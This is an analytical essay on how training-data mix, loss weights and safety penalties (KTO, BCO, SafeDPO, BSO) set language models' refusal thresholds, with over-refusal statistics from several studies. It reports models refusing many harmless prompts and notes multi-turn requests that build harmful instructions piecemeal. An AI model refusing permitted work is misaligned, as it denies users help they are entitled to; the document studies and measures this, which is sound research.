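People will seldom disagree about whether "I can't help with that" is a refusal, and an outside auditor can count refusals without knowing the subject. The output-level standard in OpenAI's policy is "meaningful facilitation," meaning whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. Judging that requires knowing the subject, what information is already easy to find, and which missing detail would stop an amateur.

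GPT-5's reply to the fireworks question opens with "Sorry" and declines to give the numbers. It then names the relevant safety standards, advises the user to get the manufacturer's data, and offers to draw up a circuit model without numbers. A program that searches for apologies would count this as a refusal, but Yuan and colleagues present it as high-level guidance with constructive alternatives. Changing the counting rule could therefore change a model's measured refusal rate even if its behaviour stayed the same.

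Grading outputs also makes the threshold depend on the grader. Yuan and colleagues' reviewers rated safety from 0 to 3, and the analysis counted "borderline safe" as safe and "borderline unsafe" as unsafe. Assigning a training reward anywhere between 0 and 1 requires a similar judgement. If a developer uses a model as the grader, that model's criterion shapes the rewards, much as a human rater's leniency shapes the labels. Outsiders can read a published policy, but without the grader they can't tell what score a particular half-answer would have received.

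Conversations add another difficulty because a user can start with general questions and work towards specifics. Each reply may look like harmless guidance, even when the replies together amount to instructions. OpenAI's current tests include conversations in which no single message reveals the user's intent, so the graders have to judge more than one reply at a time.

The objection is right about cost, but it overstates how reliable request-level labels are. Deciding which requests deserved a refusal is harder than counting refusals. Yuan and colleagues describe intent as fairly subjective, giving "exploit this buffer overflow" as an example, and say that their intent classifier tends to label dual-use prompts malicious. Auditors could keep the advantages of both approaches by recording, for every reply, whether the model declined any part of the request and how much harm the remaining content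 could do. The first would preserve a simple count of refusals, and the second would catch dangerous details in a reply that begins with an apology.

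## Base rates: how the mix of training examples moves the line

Datasets that label each response separately as good or bad are rarely balanced. Users of a popular model give mostly thumbs-up, while a team searching for failures collects mostly thumbs-down. An ordinary classifier trained on unbalanced data shifts its decision boundary to favor the more common label. A language model can make this adjustment only partly, because its probabilities must sum to one, but the proportion of refusals among its training examples still affects how readily it refuses.

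### The log-odds offset

Suppose a dataset contains n_D answers marked good (desirable) and n_U marked bad (undesirable), and the loss multiplies each good example by a weight λ_D and each bad one by λ_U. Take one particular answer to one particular prompt. Let p_good be its share of the good examples and p_bad its share of the bad ones. With a cross-entropy loss and an acceptability threshold of δ, the total upward push on its reward r is λ_D n_D p_good σ(δ − r), and the total downward push is λ_U n_U p_bad σ(r − δ). Since σ(r − δ) / σ(δ − r) = e^(r − δ), the two pushes balance when

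r − δ = log(p_good / p_bad) + log(λ_D n_D / λ_U n_U)

The first logarithm depends on the answer, while the second, the log-odds offset, is the same for every answer in the dataset. With one good example for every ten bad ones and equal weights, the offset is log 0.1 ≈ −2.3, so an answer must be ten times as common among the good examples as among the bad ones to reach the threshold.

When the weights are equal, the right-hand side is the log-odds that a rater marks the answer good, and the threshold falls at answers that half the raters approve. If the developer sets λ_D n_D = λ_U n_U, the offset disappears, and the threshold moves to answers whose approval rate matches the dataset's average. For example, if 80% of all labels are good, an answer that 70% of raters approve scores 0.85 above the threshold with equal weights but 0.54 below it after rebalancing.

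In KTO, the upward push from good labels and the downward push from bad labels vary with the reward in the same way, so they have no such balance point. KTO raises an answer whenever λ_D n_D p_good exceeds λ_U n_U p_bad and lowers it otherwise. The offset therefore affects which answers KTO raises, whereas in cross-entropy it affects how far their rewards move.

### Resampling changes what zero means

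Developers often balance a dataset by discarding or duplicating examples, which has the same effect as changing the weights. Rho and Lee warn against doing this to their reward model, whose zero is supposed to mean "good enough". They cite a result that the economists Manski and Lerman published in 1977 about samples selected by people's choices. If Q is the natural share of each choice and H its share after resampling, the estimated reward is off by

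log(H_accept / Q_accept) − log(H_reject / Q_reject)

If raters accept 80% of answers and the developer resamples to an even split, the error is log(0.5/0.8) − log(0.5/0.2) = −1.39. This shift moved the 70% answer from 0.85 to −0.54. The ranking of answers stays the same, but the reward model now rejects some answers that most raters accept. Rho and Lee recommend leaving the imbalance alone and treating it as evidence about the model that wrote the answers, which is not good enough if raters reject nearly everything.

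Ethayarajh and colleagues give nearly the opposite advice for KTO. They recommend choosing weights that roughly cancel the imbalance. The two recommendations suit different uses of the reward. Users of Rho and Lee's reward will compare it with zero to decide whether to show an answer, while KTO uses its implicit reward only to train the policy. The policy cannot represent most of the offset anyway.

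### What a policy can absorb

Suppose the offset required an implicit reward of −2.3 on every possible answer to a prompt. With β = 0.1, the policy would have to give each answer e^−23, or about a ten-billionth, of its probability under the reference model. The probabilities would then sum to about a ten-billionth, but they must sum to 1, so the policy cannot shift the implicit rewards of all answers by the same nonzero amount.

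A dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the possible answers, so the rewards of all its answers can fall together if the lost probability goes to answers that nobody rated. Too much weight on bad examples can therefore push a policy towards text that the data contain no information about. Good examples carry less of this risk because they show which answers should become more likely.

A model can easily represent a shift between two groups of answers. If the reference model refuses a request 1% of the time and β = 0.1, raising the implicit reward of refusals by 0.194 and lowering that of compliant answers by 0.006 brings the refusal rate to 7%, and the probabilities still sum to one. The offset cancels when the two rewards are compared, because it adds the same amount to both. The reward of refusals rises relative to that of compliant answers if refusals make up a larger share of the good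 examples than of the bad ones. Two datasets with equal numbers of good and bad labels can therefore have very different effects on refusals, depending on which answers are labeled good and which bad.

### Discarding good or bad examples

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO's tolerance of imbalance by discarding more and more of the good examples before training Llama-7B. At the extreme they dropped 90%, leaving one good example for every ten bad ones, and set λ_D = 13.33 and λ_U = 1. The KTO model still outperformed a DPO model trained on the full set of pairs.

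The weights explain why this imbalance did not overwhelm the good labels. An answer now has a tenth of its former good labels, but each counts 13.33 times as much as a bad label. KTO therefore raises the answer's probability if its original odds of a good label exceeded 1 / (0.1 × 13.33) = 0.75. That corresponds to 43% approval, close to the 50% threshold for the full dataset with equal weights. Without the extra weight on good labels, an answer would have needed 91% approval in the original data.

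The choice of 13.33 follows a rule of thumb that λ_D n_D / λ_U n_U should lie between 1 and 1.5, which keeps the offset between 0 and 0.41. Ethayarajh and colleagues found this range by experiment and don't present it as a hard rule. For preventing toxic output, they suggest a ratio below 1 may work better, since the weights can also reflect how serious each error is.

Weights can restore the balance between the classes, but not the variety lost when examples are discarded. Jindal and colleagues trained a diffusion language model and removed examples from either class while keeping λ_D n_D equal to λ_U n_U. Removing good examples reduced the win rate much more than removing bad ones. They attribute this to "gain sensitivity", meaning that good examples contribute more to the result. One plausible reason is that probabilities must sum to one, and a bad example rules out only one answer among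 a great many. Their result is compatible with KTO's success after losing 90% of the good data, because that test compared KTO with DPO, which a weakened KTO model can still beat. Refusal rates are not reported for either experiment.

### When good and bad labels come from different prompts

Even when the totals of thumbs-up and thumbs-down are equal, they can be unevenly spread across prompts. Jung and colleagues describe a model that writes well but codes badly, so its thumbs-up come mostly from writing prompts and its thumbs-down mostly from coding prompts. A classifier could do well on this dataset by recognising the topic and ignoring the answer. In the formula, log(p_good / p_bad) is the sum of a term for the prompt and a term for the answer given the prompt. The prompt term is the same for every answer to that prompt, so the policy can't represent it, but it still distorts the training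 updates. The policy also sees few examples of good code, because most of the coding examples are answers to avoid.

BCO corrects for this by multiplying each bad example's loss by

p⁺(x) / p⁻(x)

where p⁺(x) is how common that kind of prompt is in the thumbs-up data and p⁻(x) how common it is in the thumbs-down data. If writing accounts for 80% of thumbs-up and 20% of thumbs-down, a bad piece of writing gets a weight of 4 and a bad piece of code a weight of 1/4. Both classes then have the same mix of topics. To estimate the ratio, Jung and colleagues convert prompts to numerical vectors with a small text model and train a logistic regression to predict whether a prompt came from the thumbs-up data. The predicted odds serve as the weight.

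Those odds equal the desired ratio only if the two classes are the same size, as the paper's appendix assumes. With one good example for every ten bad ones, the odds are ten times too small. BCO's loss, as written in the paper, averages each class separately, so this error would add an unintended offset of log 10 = 2.3 in favour of "good". An implementation that sums over all examples would not have this offset, because having ten times as many bad examples would cancel the error.

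In one test, Jung and colleagues took good answers mainly from a set of chat prompts and bad answers mainly from a set of standard language tasks. When only a quarter of the data came from prompts with both kinds of answer, KTO and BCO without matching did worse on the language tasks than the starting model, while BCO with matching did better. In a second test, they split GPT-3.5-turbo's answers into thumbs-up and thumbs-down by score. The trained model's win rate against GPT-3.5-turbo was 12.2% with plain cross-entropy, 13.8% with the reward shift δ, 14.8% with matching and 16.2% with both. The gains from the shift and from matching roughly add up, which suggests that they fix separate problems.

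The drawback of the correction in this example is that the model learns least from its coding failures, which are what users complained about. Jung and colleagues also tried weighting the good examples to match the topics of the bad ones. That version gave the best result on one of three datasets but did worse than no matching on another.

Unpaired data is much less of a problem than mismatched topics. When Ethayarajh and colleagues kept only one answer per prompt from a dataset of conversations, discarding 72% of the data, KTO's win rate fell only from 65% to 63%. The good and bad answers no longer shared prompts, but their prompts were presumably still similar.

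### What the theory predicts for refusals

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest place to test the effect of the mix on refusals, because it has only good examples and no β. Suppose the data pair every harmful request with a refusal and every harmless one with a helpful answer. For requests with a given amount of evidence of harm, cross-entropy is lowest when the model's refusal probability equals the share of refusals among such examples:

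log-odds of refusing = log(likelihood under "harmful" / likelihood under "harmless") + log(refusals / helpful answers)

If the model gives whichever response is likelier, it refuses when the evidence is more than k times as likely under "harmful" as under "harmless", where k is the number of helpful answers per refusal in the training data. An ideal observer would follow the same rule if it took the training mix as the base rate and treated the two errors as equally bad. The criterion should be c = ln(k) / d′, and changing the mix should not change d′.

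*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) provides data for a test. They fine-tuned five models that can handle Arabic and measured refusals on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts, all written by people. An automatic judge decided which replies were refusals. The study reports only refusal rates. The values of d′ and c below are this report's calculations from those rates.

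With refusals alone in the training data, k is zero and c should fall without limit, and the models came close to that. After ten training steps, or 320 examples, ALLaM and Llama-3-8B refused practically every prompt, harmless or harmful, and Fanar refused 96% of the harmless ones. The two Qwen models changed more slowly but refused more than 80% of harmless prompts after 960 examples. Before reaching that point, Qwen 7B had gone from refusing 8.2% of harmless and 70.0% of harmful prompts to refusing 38.6% and 98.0%. Its c had fallen from 0.4 to −0.9, while d′ had risen only from 1.9 to 2.3, so most of the early change was in strictness.

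Adding helpful examples restored the distinction. For each model, the table compares the training mixes with the most and the fewest refusal examples that Zbib and colleagues tried. Each operating point gives the percentage of harmless prompts refused, then the percentage of harmful prompts refused.

| Model | Helpful/refusal mix | Operating points | Rise in c | Predicted rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
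| ALLaM | 70/30 to 95/5 | 28.1/94.7 to 17.7/92.4 | 0.27 | 0.9 |
| Fanar | 75/25 to 95/5 | 14.9/88.2 to 8.6/79.0 | 0.35 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 70/30 to 95/5 | 35.9/95.5 to 26.1/93.5 | 0.23 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 70/30 to 95/5 | 35.3/96.3 to 22.6/92.0 | 0.38 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70/30 to 95/5 | 30.6/96.0 to 18.8/92.0 | 0.36 | 0.9 |

All five models became more lenient when refusals were scarcer, as the theory predicts, and d′ changed by less than 0.2 in each. But the criterion moved only a quarter to two-fifths of the predicted distance. People in perception experiments also move their criteria less than would be ideal, though there is no reason to assume the cause is the same.

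The criterion's level is even further from the prediction. At 95/5, a model with d′ = 2.3 should have a criterion of about 1.3, refusing 45% of harmful prompts and less than 1% of harmless ones. The real models refused 79% to 93% of harmful prompts and 9% to 26% of harmless ones. Fine-tuning on 95% helpful answers made Qwen 7B stricter, lowering its criterion from 0.43 to −0.26.

Zbib and colleagues warn that their comparisons "do not estimate causal ratio effects". They did not equalise the amount of training across mixes, no longer had the exact number of examples for each, and ran most configurations once. They reran some mixes with the training files in different orders, and treat the order as having no effect because the software reshuffled the examples. But ALLaM's criterion at 80/20 ranged from −0.48 to 0.09 across five runs, a spread twice as large as the change in the table. The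 two Qwen models varied by less than 0.1 at that mix, so their shifts of 0.36 and 0.38 are better evidence that the mix moves the criterion.

### The same DPO pairs, opposite results

After fine-tuning, Zbib and colleagues applied DPO with 10,000 pairs that ranked a refusal above a harmful answer and 10,000 that ranked a helpful answer above a refusal. Qwen 7B's scores went from 18.6/92.4 to 13.7/89.5, and Llama's from 22.0/92.8 to 31.3/96.2. Sensitivity hardly changed (2.33 to 2.35 for Qwen, 2.23 to 2.26 for Llama), but the criterion rose by 0.19 in Qwen and fell by 0.30 in Llama.

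The data mix alone cannot explain why the same pairs made one model more lenient and the other stricter. DPO has no offset that can adjust to the mix, and its result depends on the starting model. ALLaM and Qwen 3B also became more lenient, but each lost about 0.2 in d′.

In a second set of DPO runs, the 10,000 harmless pairs compared two helpful answers, so nothing in the data favoured helping over refusing. Llama still ended at 28.3/94.5 and Qwen 7B at 14.7/90.3, close to the results from the runs where those pairs favoured a helpful answer over a refusal. It is also puzzling that 10,000 explicit preferences for helping made little difference. Perhaps the prompts were so plainly harmless that the models were already unlikely to refuse them.

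### The mix near the boundary

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites an observation from earlier work that training data with about 5% refusals is often enough for safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts. The formula contains a likely explanation. A request's log-odds depend on how many training examples of the same kind have refusals and how many have helpful answers. Thousands of recipes and essay questions have little effect on how the model treats a question that mentions breaking into a filing cabinet. If every training example of that kind ends in a refusal, the local mix is 100% refusals, whatever the overall ratio.

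In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training prompts to remove the harm and keep everything else. A request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents, for example, became one about opening it "legally and securely". They then trained a version of Llama-3-8B with its refusals removed. Before training, the model refused 4% of the rewritten prompts. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them, and when helpful examples carried 80% of the loss weight, it still refused 71%. With looser paraphrases, which resembled the harmful originals less, the refusal rate fell to 45%.

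Xue and colleagues then compared two sources of helpful examples, about 22,000 general instructions and 248 prompts made by this rewriting:

| Prompts for the Llama model | Before training | 22,000 general examples | 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| OR-Bench hard set (harmless), refused | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful), refused | 14% | 99% | 92% |

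The smaller set worked far better because it supplied helpful answers to the kinds of prompts that had been getting refusals. However, the model still refused more than half of the hardest harmless prompts, and it also refused fewer harmful ones.

The theory's predictions also fit better when refusals are counted near the boundary. *Refuse without Refusal* reports how often Llama-3.1-8B refused harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, after training with different numbers of stock refusals. On the safe prompts in the XSTest benchmark, the refusal rate was 52% with 256 stock refusals, 68% with 512, 76% with 1,024 and 84% with 2,048. If the other training data stayed the same, each doubling should add log 2 = 0.69 to the log-odds of refusing, or 2.08 over the three doublings. The actual increase was 1.58, about three-quarters of the prediction. On a second set of harmless look-alike prompts,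 it was 1.15, just over half the prediction.

In the same experiment, the refusal rate on XSTest stayed between 25% and 29%, with no consistent trend, as the number of reasons-only safety examples rose from 256 to 1,024. The content of the examples therefore matters as well as their number.

Poor labels can even reverse the effect. *DataRx* (2026) mixed safety examples into training on school mathematics and found that safer models generally refused more harmless prompts. But adding more examples from BeaverTails, a dataset of questions with answers of uneven safety, made the models less safe. One of its supposed safety examples answers a question about slipping an insect into someone's food with advice on how to do it, so a developer who counts it as a refusal overstates the share of refusals in the mix.

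### Over-refusal without refusal examples

Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, conclude that safe replies in the training data are not the reason for over-refusal. Their training data contained no refusals. It combined 20,000 ordinary instructions and answers with 1,000 toxic prompts and harmful answers, and they used losses that pushed the model away from the harmful answers. As the models became safer, they refused more harmless prompts that resembled toxic ones. Plotted against safety, their over-refusal followed the same curve as that of models trained on safe replies to the same toxic prompts.

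Their experiment shows convincingly that over-refusal can arise without examples of refusing, but the evidence from varying the number of such examples suggests that they still have an effect. Both findings make sense if over-refusal depends on the local mix of training signals for and against complying. In both kinds of training, every toxic-sounding prompt teaches the model not to comply, either by rewarding a refusal or by penalising a harmful answer. Penalising a harmful answer makes other responses more likely, and a refusal is a natural candidate. Signal detection theory would also predict a shared curve for models with similar sensitivity and different criteria.

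Another test by Lu and colleagues supports the importance of the local mix, although changing it did not solve the problem. They added 3,335 harmless prompts that contained words from the toxic ones, each paired with a helpful answer. With these examples added, neither of their losses made the model as safe as before. Increasing the penalty on harmful answers made the model reply in languages other than English, an example of probability shifting to unintended answers.

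The comparison included KTO, with the 1,000 harmful answers marked bad, the 20,000 ordinary ones marked good, and weights tuned as Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest. It did not reach similar safety. All the good labels came from ordinary prompts and all the bad ones from toxic prompts, which is the most extreme form of the mismatch that BCO tries to correct. Neither class weights nor matching can fix this, because there are no good answers to toxic prompts that could be given more weight.

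### From the training mix to real traffic

Harmful requests make up a much larger share of training sets and benchmarks than of the requests most services receive. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones, and one request in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 requests, it correctly refuses 95 and wrongly refuses 1,998, so only about one refusal in 22 is correct.

The next table shows how this share depends on the traffic, for that model and for one with the same rates as the fine-tuned Qwen 7B in the Arabic study (92.4% and 18.6%). The first row uses that study's mix of test prompts.

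| Harmful share of requests | Warranted refusals, 95% and 2% | Warranted refusals, 92.4% and 18.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 10.4% | 85% | 37% |
| 5% | 71% | 21% |
| 1% | 32% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.5% |

Both models' refusal rates are the same in every row. A user who gets mostly unwarranted refusals may think the model has become worse at judging requests, even though only the traffic differs from the test.

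A threshold can be right even if only a small share of its refusals are warranted. With one harmful request in 1,000, the first model's threshold is the best one if a miss is about 470 times as bad as a false refusal. But if a developer chose the threshold for a mix with 5% harmful requests and nothing else changed, ln(k) should rise by ln(999/19) = 4.0 for real traffic. At this model's d′ of 3.7, the criterion should rise by about 1.1.

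Correcting a separate classifier that screens requests only requires subtracting the log-odds of the training mix from its score and adding those of the real traffic. The Manski–Lerman formula gives the same adjustment. A policy has no single score to adjust. Its refusal behavior is spread through its weights, and the Arabic experiments suggest that retraining on a different mix would shift that behavior by an amount that is hard to predict.

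Real traffic can also differ in how it is written. Many people write Arabic in Latin letters, which is known as Arabizi. On a set of synthetic Arabizi prompts, the fine-tuned Qwen 7B refused 11.2% of the harmless requests and 43.3% of the harmful ones. That gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.0, compared with 2.3 on the main test, which was mostly in standard Arabic. The exact Arabizi figure is uncertain because the judge was less accurate on those prompts. Adjusting for the frequency of harmful requests would not recover the lost sensitivity, so a developer would have to measure refusals separately for each form of writing that users use.

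## Unequal costs of the two errors

The weights λ_D and λ_U can be used to correct an imbalance, but also to make one mistake count more than the other. The same weights have different effects in KTO and in cross-entropy. Other methods instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward of every unsafe answer.

### KTO's minimum share of approvals

Suppose many raters judge the same answer and a share p of them approve of it. Suppose also that the dataset is balanced overall, so the weights have no imbalance to correct. KTO's average loss on the answer is

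pλ_D [1 − σ(r − βz0)] + (1 − p)λ_U σ(r − βz0)

which rearranges to

pλ_D + [(1 − p)λ_U − pλ_D] σ(r − βz0)

With z0 fixed, the last factor rises with r, so raising r lowers the loss only if the second square bracket is negative. That requires

p > λ_U / (λ_D + λ_U)

When approval and disapproval have equal weight, KTO raises an answer's probability if more than half the raters approve of it. If disapproval is weighted three times as heavily (λ_U = 3, λ_D = 1), the threshold rises to 75%, so KTO lowers the probability of an answer with 74% approval until the gradient becomes negligible.

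Cross-entropy has the balance point derived earlier, which with balanced data puts the answer's score relative to the acceptability threshold at log [p / (1 − p)] + log(λ_D / λ_U). Tripling λ_U subtracts log 3 = 1.10 from every score:

| Approval | KTO, equal weights | KTO, λ_U = 3 | Cross-entropy score, equal weights | Cross-entropy score, λ_U = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Down | Down | −0.41 | −1.50 |
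| 60% | Up | Down | 0.41 | −0.69 |
| 74% | Up | Down | 1.05 | −0.05 |
| 76% | Up | Up | 1.15 | 0.05 |
| 95% | Up | Up | 2.94 | 1.85 |

Both losses set the acceptability threshold at 75%, but cross-entropy gives answers on either side of it almost the same score, while KTO pushes them in opposite directions. The cross-entropy shift is a shared offset, so it also cancels when a refusal is compared with a compliant answer.

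In KTO, a heavier weight on bad outputs can even lower the odds of the answer most raters prefer. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when raters disagree about two answers, KTO with equal weights always raises those odds. The bracket above, which comes from their proof, shows what happens when the weights differ. Suppose a model can only refuse or comply, 70% of raters prefer the refusal, and λ_U = 3. Both answers now fall short of the 75% approval they need, so KTO pushes both down, the refusal with a net weight of 0.2 and the compliant answer with 1.8. But pushing down an answer's log-probability has little effect when that answer already dominates. If the model starts out complying more than nine times as often as it refuses, the first update makes refusals even rarer. A real model could move the lost probability to other answers, but these may not be better.

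### Cost-sensitive classification

The approval rule is a standard result in the theory of classifiers. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, shows that a classifier should say "positive" when the probability of that class is at least

cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

provided correct decisions cost nothing. If "positive" means "good answer", a false positive is a bad answer accepted as good. Setting its cost to λ_U and the cost of rejecting a good answer to λ_D gives KTO's rule.

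Elkan also proves how to get this behaviour from a classifier that ignores costs and uses a 50% cut-off. Multiplying the number of negative examples by 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, which is the same as setting λ_U = 3, makes the classifier act as if the cut-off were 75%. But Elkan advises against doing this with the standard methods of the time, because changing the mix of examples had little effect on them. He recommends learning probabilities from the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards, so that the developer can later revise the costs and move the cut-off without retraining.

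KTO builds the cost ratio into the policy, so nobody can adjust it separately. Unweighted cross-entropy is closer to Elkan's procedure, but a language model that just writes an answer has no later step at which to apply costs. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) adds such a step in words. In one of its examples, a false positive costs 20, a false negative costs 80, and the event has a probability of 30%. The expected cost is 14 for acting and 24 for holding back, so the correct decision is to act. If the prompt leaves out either cost, the correct reply is that information is missing. By that standard, an instruction to "avoid harmful answers" does not determine the refusal threshold, because it gives no cost for a false refusal.

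### What happened when KTO's weights changed

Ethayarajh and colleagues varied λ_D while keeping λ_U at 1, again training Zephyr for one pass over UltraFeedback:

| λ_D | Approval needed | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.75 | 57% | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 1.33 | 43% | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| 2 | 33% | 43.0 | 45.3 |
| Before KTO | – | 39.0 | 46.3 |

Equal weights gave the best score on both MMLU and BBH. Giving bad outputs twice the weight of good ones lowered the BBH score to 30.5, far below the score before KTO, but the MMLU score stayed within about a point of the best run. In the experiments with imbalanced data, the best weighted ratio was 4 to 3 in favour of good examples on three datasets and 1 to 1 on UltraFeedback.

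These results provide little evidence about refusals. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that good examples deserve slightly more weight because most benchmarks reward producing good outputs more than avoiding bad ones. They tentatively advise giving bad outputs more total weight when the goal is to prevent toxicity, but they report no experiment to support this.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues more generally for weighting negative feedback heavily, because a "bad" label rules out a region of possible answers while a "good" label only suggests one point among infinitely many. It cites KTO's success as support, but KTO weights the two labels equally by default. The psychology that inspired KTO includes loss aversion, and the median person weights losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. That ratio would translate into a 69% approval requirement, and the closest setting in the sweep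 is the one that damaged BBH. Jindal and colleagues' experiment is also evidence against weighting negative feedback more heavily, since losing good examples did more damage than losing bad ones.

### A fixed penalty for unsafe answers

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, and Nguyen and colleagues, in BSO, start from pairs in which raters have picked the more helpful answer and labelled each answer safe (s = 0) or unsafe (s = 1). Nguyen and colleagues define the reward as

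helpfulness r − C × s

where C is a positive number. At the optimum, the gap between two answers' implicit rewards equals the gap in their penalised rewards, so the gap in helpfulness alone is the implicit gap plus C(s_w − s_l). Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry model gives the loss

−log σ(implicit reward of the winner − implicit reward of the loser + C(s_w − s_l))

When both answers have the same safety label, the loss is ordinary DPO. When the winner is safe and the loser unsafe, the last term is −C, and the winner's implicit reward must exceed the loser's by more than C before the model gives the winner a probability above 50%. Kim and colleagues had already introduced the same term as a safety margin, without deriving it from a penalty.

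In the log-odds formula for refusals, the penalty adds C/β to the log-odds of refusing rather than giving an unsafe answer. With β = 0.1, a penalty of 0.5 adds 5, which raises the refusal rate from 1% to 60% if the two answers are otherwise equally rewarding.

C is measured in log-odds of preference because r comes from the Bradley–Terry model. A penalty of C = 5 cancels the advantage of an unsafe answer that raters find more helpful than the safe one by odds of 148 to 1. For C = 10 the odds are 22,000 to 1, and for C = 30 they are about ten trillion to 1. The experiments used values in this range, so extra helpfulness would almost never make up for an answer being unsafe.

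### When harm is uncertain

Suppose complying is more helpful than refusing by h, and the answer would be unsafe with probability q. The expected reward of complying then exceeds that of refusing by h − qC. Leaving the reference model aside, the model should refuse when

q > h / C

This is Elkan's rule again. A false refusal costs h, and a miss has a net cost of C − h because the user still gets the help. The threshold is therefore h / (h + (C − h)) = h / C.

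If raters prefer the compliant answer nine times in ten, h = log 9 ≈ 2.2. The model should then refuse above a 44% probability of harm with C = 5, above 22% with C = 10 and above 7% with C = 30. As C grows without limit, the threshold approaches zero, and any possibility of harm justifies a refusal. The threshold also rises with how much the user would lose from a refusal, so the model should answer a request for urgent medical information at a higher risk of harm than a request for a joke.

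### Rewriting the data

Both methods edit the pairs instead of relying on a very large C, which makes training unstable. If the more helpful answer is unsafe and the other is safe, they swap the winner and the loser. If both are unsafe, they drop the pair. They then compute the loss on the remaining pairs with a smaller C.

The "very large" penalty C need not be enormous. Kim and colleagues derive how big it must be to keep the probability of unsafe answers below a chosen level. If helpfulness rewards span 5 units, the reference model gives a safe answer at least 1% of the time, and β = 0.1, a penalty of 6.2 is enough to keep unsafe answers below one in a thousand. Five of those 6.2 units are needed to offset the largest possible advantage in helpfulness.

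Swapping also changes the meaning of C. In the original pairs, C determines how far apart the two implicit rewards should be. After swapping, the safe answer wins every mixed pair, so the loss keeps falling however wide the gap gets. Nguyen and colleagues derive C from a penalty that changes the best policy, while Kim and colleagues prove that their margin doesn't change it. These claims are compatible because Kim and colleagues' proof applies after the swap, when the best policy already gives unsafe answers zero probability.

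All of this takes the safety labels as correct. A wrong label has different effects in different pairs:

| Pair | Wrong label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless, helpful answer beats a refusal | Helpful answer marked unsafe | The refusal becomes the winner |
| An unsafe answer beats a refusal | Unsafe answer marked safe | The unsafe answer remains the winner |
| Two unsafe answers | One marked safe | That answer wins by the full margin |

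The last case gives a worse result than ordinary DPO, which would at least favor the answer that raters judged more helpful. With correct labels, the method drops this pair, so training discourages neither answer. The model therefore learns nothing about refusing from a prompt whose only answers are unsafe. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their method inherits errors in the labels.

Inconsistent labels also weaken the imitation of a large C. Take the request with h = 2.2, and suppose labellers mark the compliant answer unsafe in a share q of cases. After the swap, the compliant answer wins only when the labeller calls it safe and the rater prefers it, which happens in 0.9(1 − q) of pairs. With no margin, the refusal's implicit reward overtakes once that share drops below half, at q = 44%. The same calculation for other versions of the logistic loss gives

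| Training objective | Share of "unsafe" labels at which refusing overtakes |
|---|---|
| Penalised reward, unlimited C | 0% |
| Penalised reward, C = 10 | 22% |
| Swap with a margin of 10 | 29% |
| Swap without a margin | 44% |
| Margin of 10 without the swap | 80% |

The swap counts each "unsafe" label as a preference for the refusal, and enough "safe" labels can outweigh it. In the last row, the margin makes the loss nearly zero whenever an unsafe answer wins, so those pairs have little influence. Only the few pairs in which the refusal won push the model towards refusing. If the labels reflect the uncertainty, neither the swap nor the margin will give a developer a model that refuses at a 1% risk of harm.

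### What the experiments measured

Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 training pairs and 3,000 test pairs. Separate reward and cost models scored one answer to each test prompt. For both trained models, BSO did better than supervised fine-tuning, Safe RLHF, SafeDPO and SACPO on helpfulness and the share of safe answers. The paper shows the scores only in plots.

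On the Qwen model they tried penalties of 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 45 and 50. Low values left many unsafe answers, 30 gave the best combination of results, and results worsened from 40 upwards. They attribute the decline to excessive caution but did not measure refusals of harmless prompts, and they mention over-refusal only as a risk. A larger penalty can't make the optimal policy less safe, so if safety fell, the optimisation must have gone wrong.

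BSO's weighting formula is a likely cause. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the logistic loss with one that gives more weight to pairs with a safe winner and an unsafe loser. At C = 30 and their preferred settings, the formula initially gives such a pair about 2 × 10^15 times the weight of an ordinary pair. They cap the overall size of each update, but this doesn't restore the balance between the pairs within it. In this experiment C therefore mostly controls which examples dominate training, so 30 shouldn't be read as the right penalty for an unsafe answer.

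Kim and colleagues tested the margin separately from the swap. Adding a margin of 10 to DPO trained on helpfulness raised the share of safe answers from 38.6% to 51.6%. If the margin worked literally as a penalty, it should have almost eliminated unsafe answers. SafeDPO, which uses both the swap and the margin, reached 97.2%, but its safety was already high without the margin. Margins from 0 to 20 made little difference to SafeDPO, while a margin of 50 reduced helpfulness.

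They did measure both refusal errors, though only at a margin of 10. On XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones and 200 unsafe prompts, the results included

| Method | Safe prompts refused, fully or partly | Unsafe prompts given a safe answer |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| P-SACPO | 1.2% | 84.5% |
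| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

On XSTest, SafeDPO prevented 31 unsafe answers and added 28 refusals of safe prompts compared with P-SACPO, a variant of SACPO. That looks like a good trade on this test, but if only 1% of requests were harmful and the same rates held, SafeDPO would add about 72 false refusals for each unsafe answer it prevented. The true figure is probably lower, because most real harmless requests are easier to recognize as safe than XSTest's.

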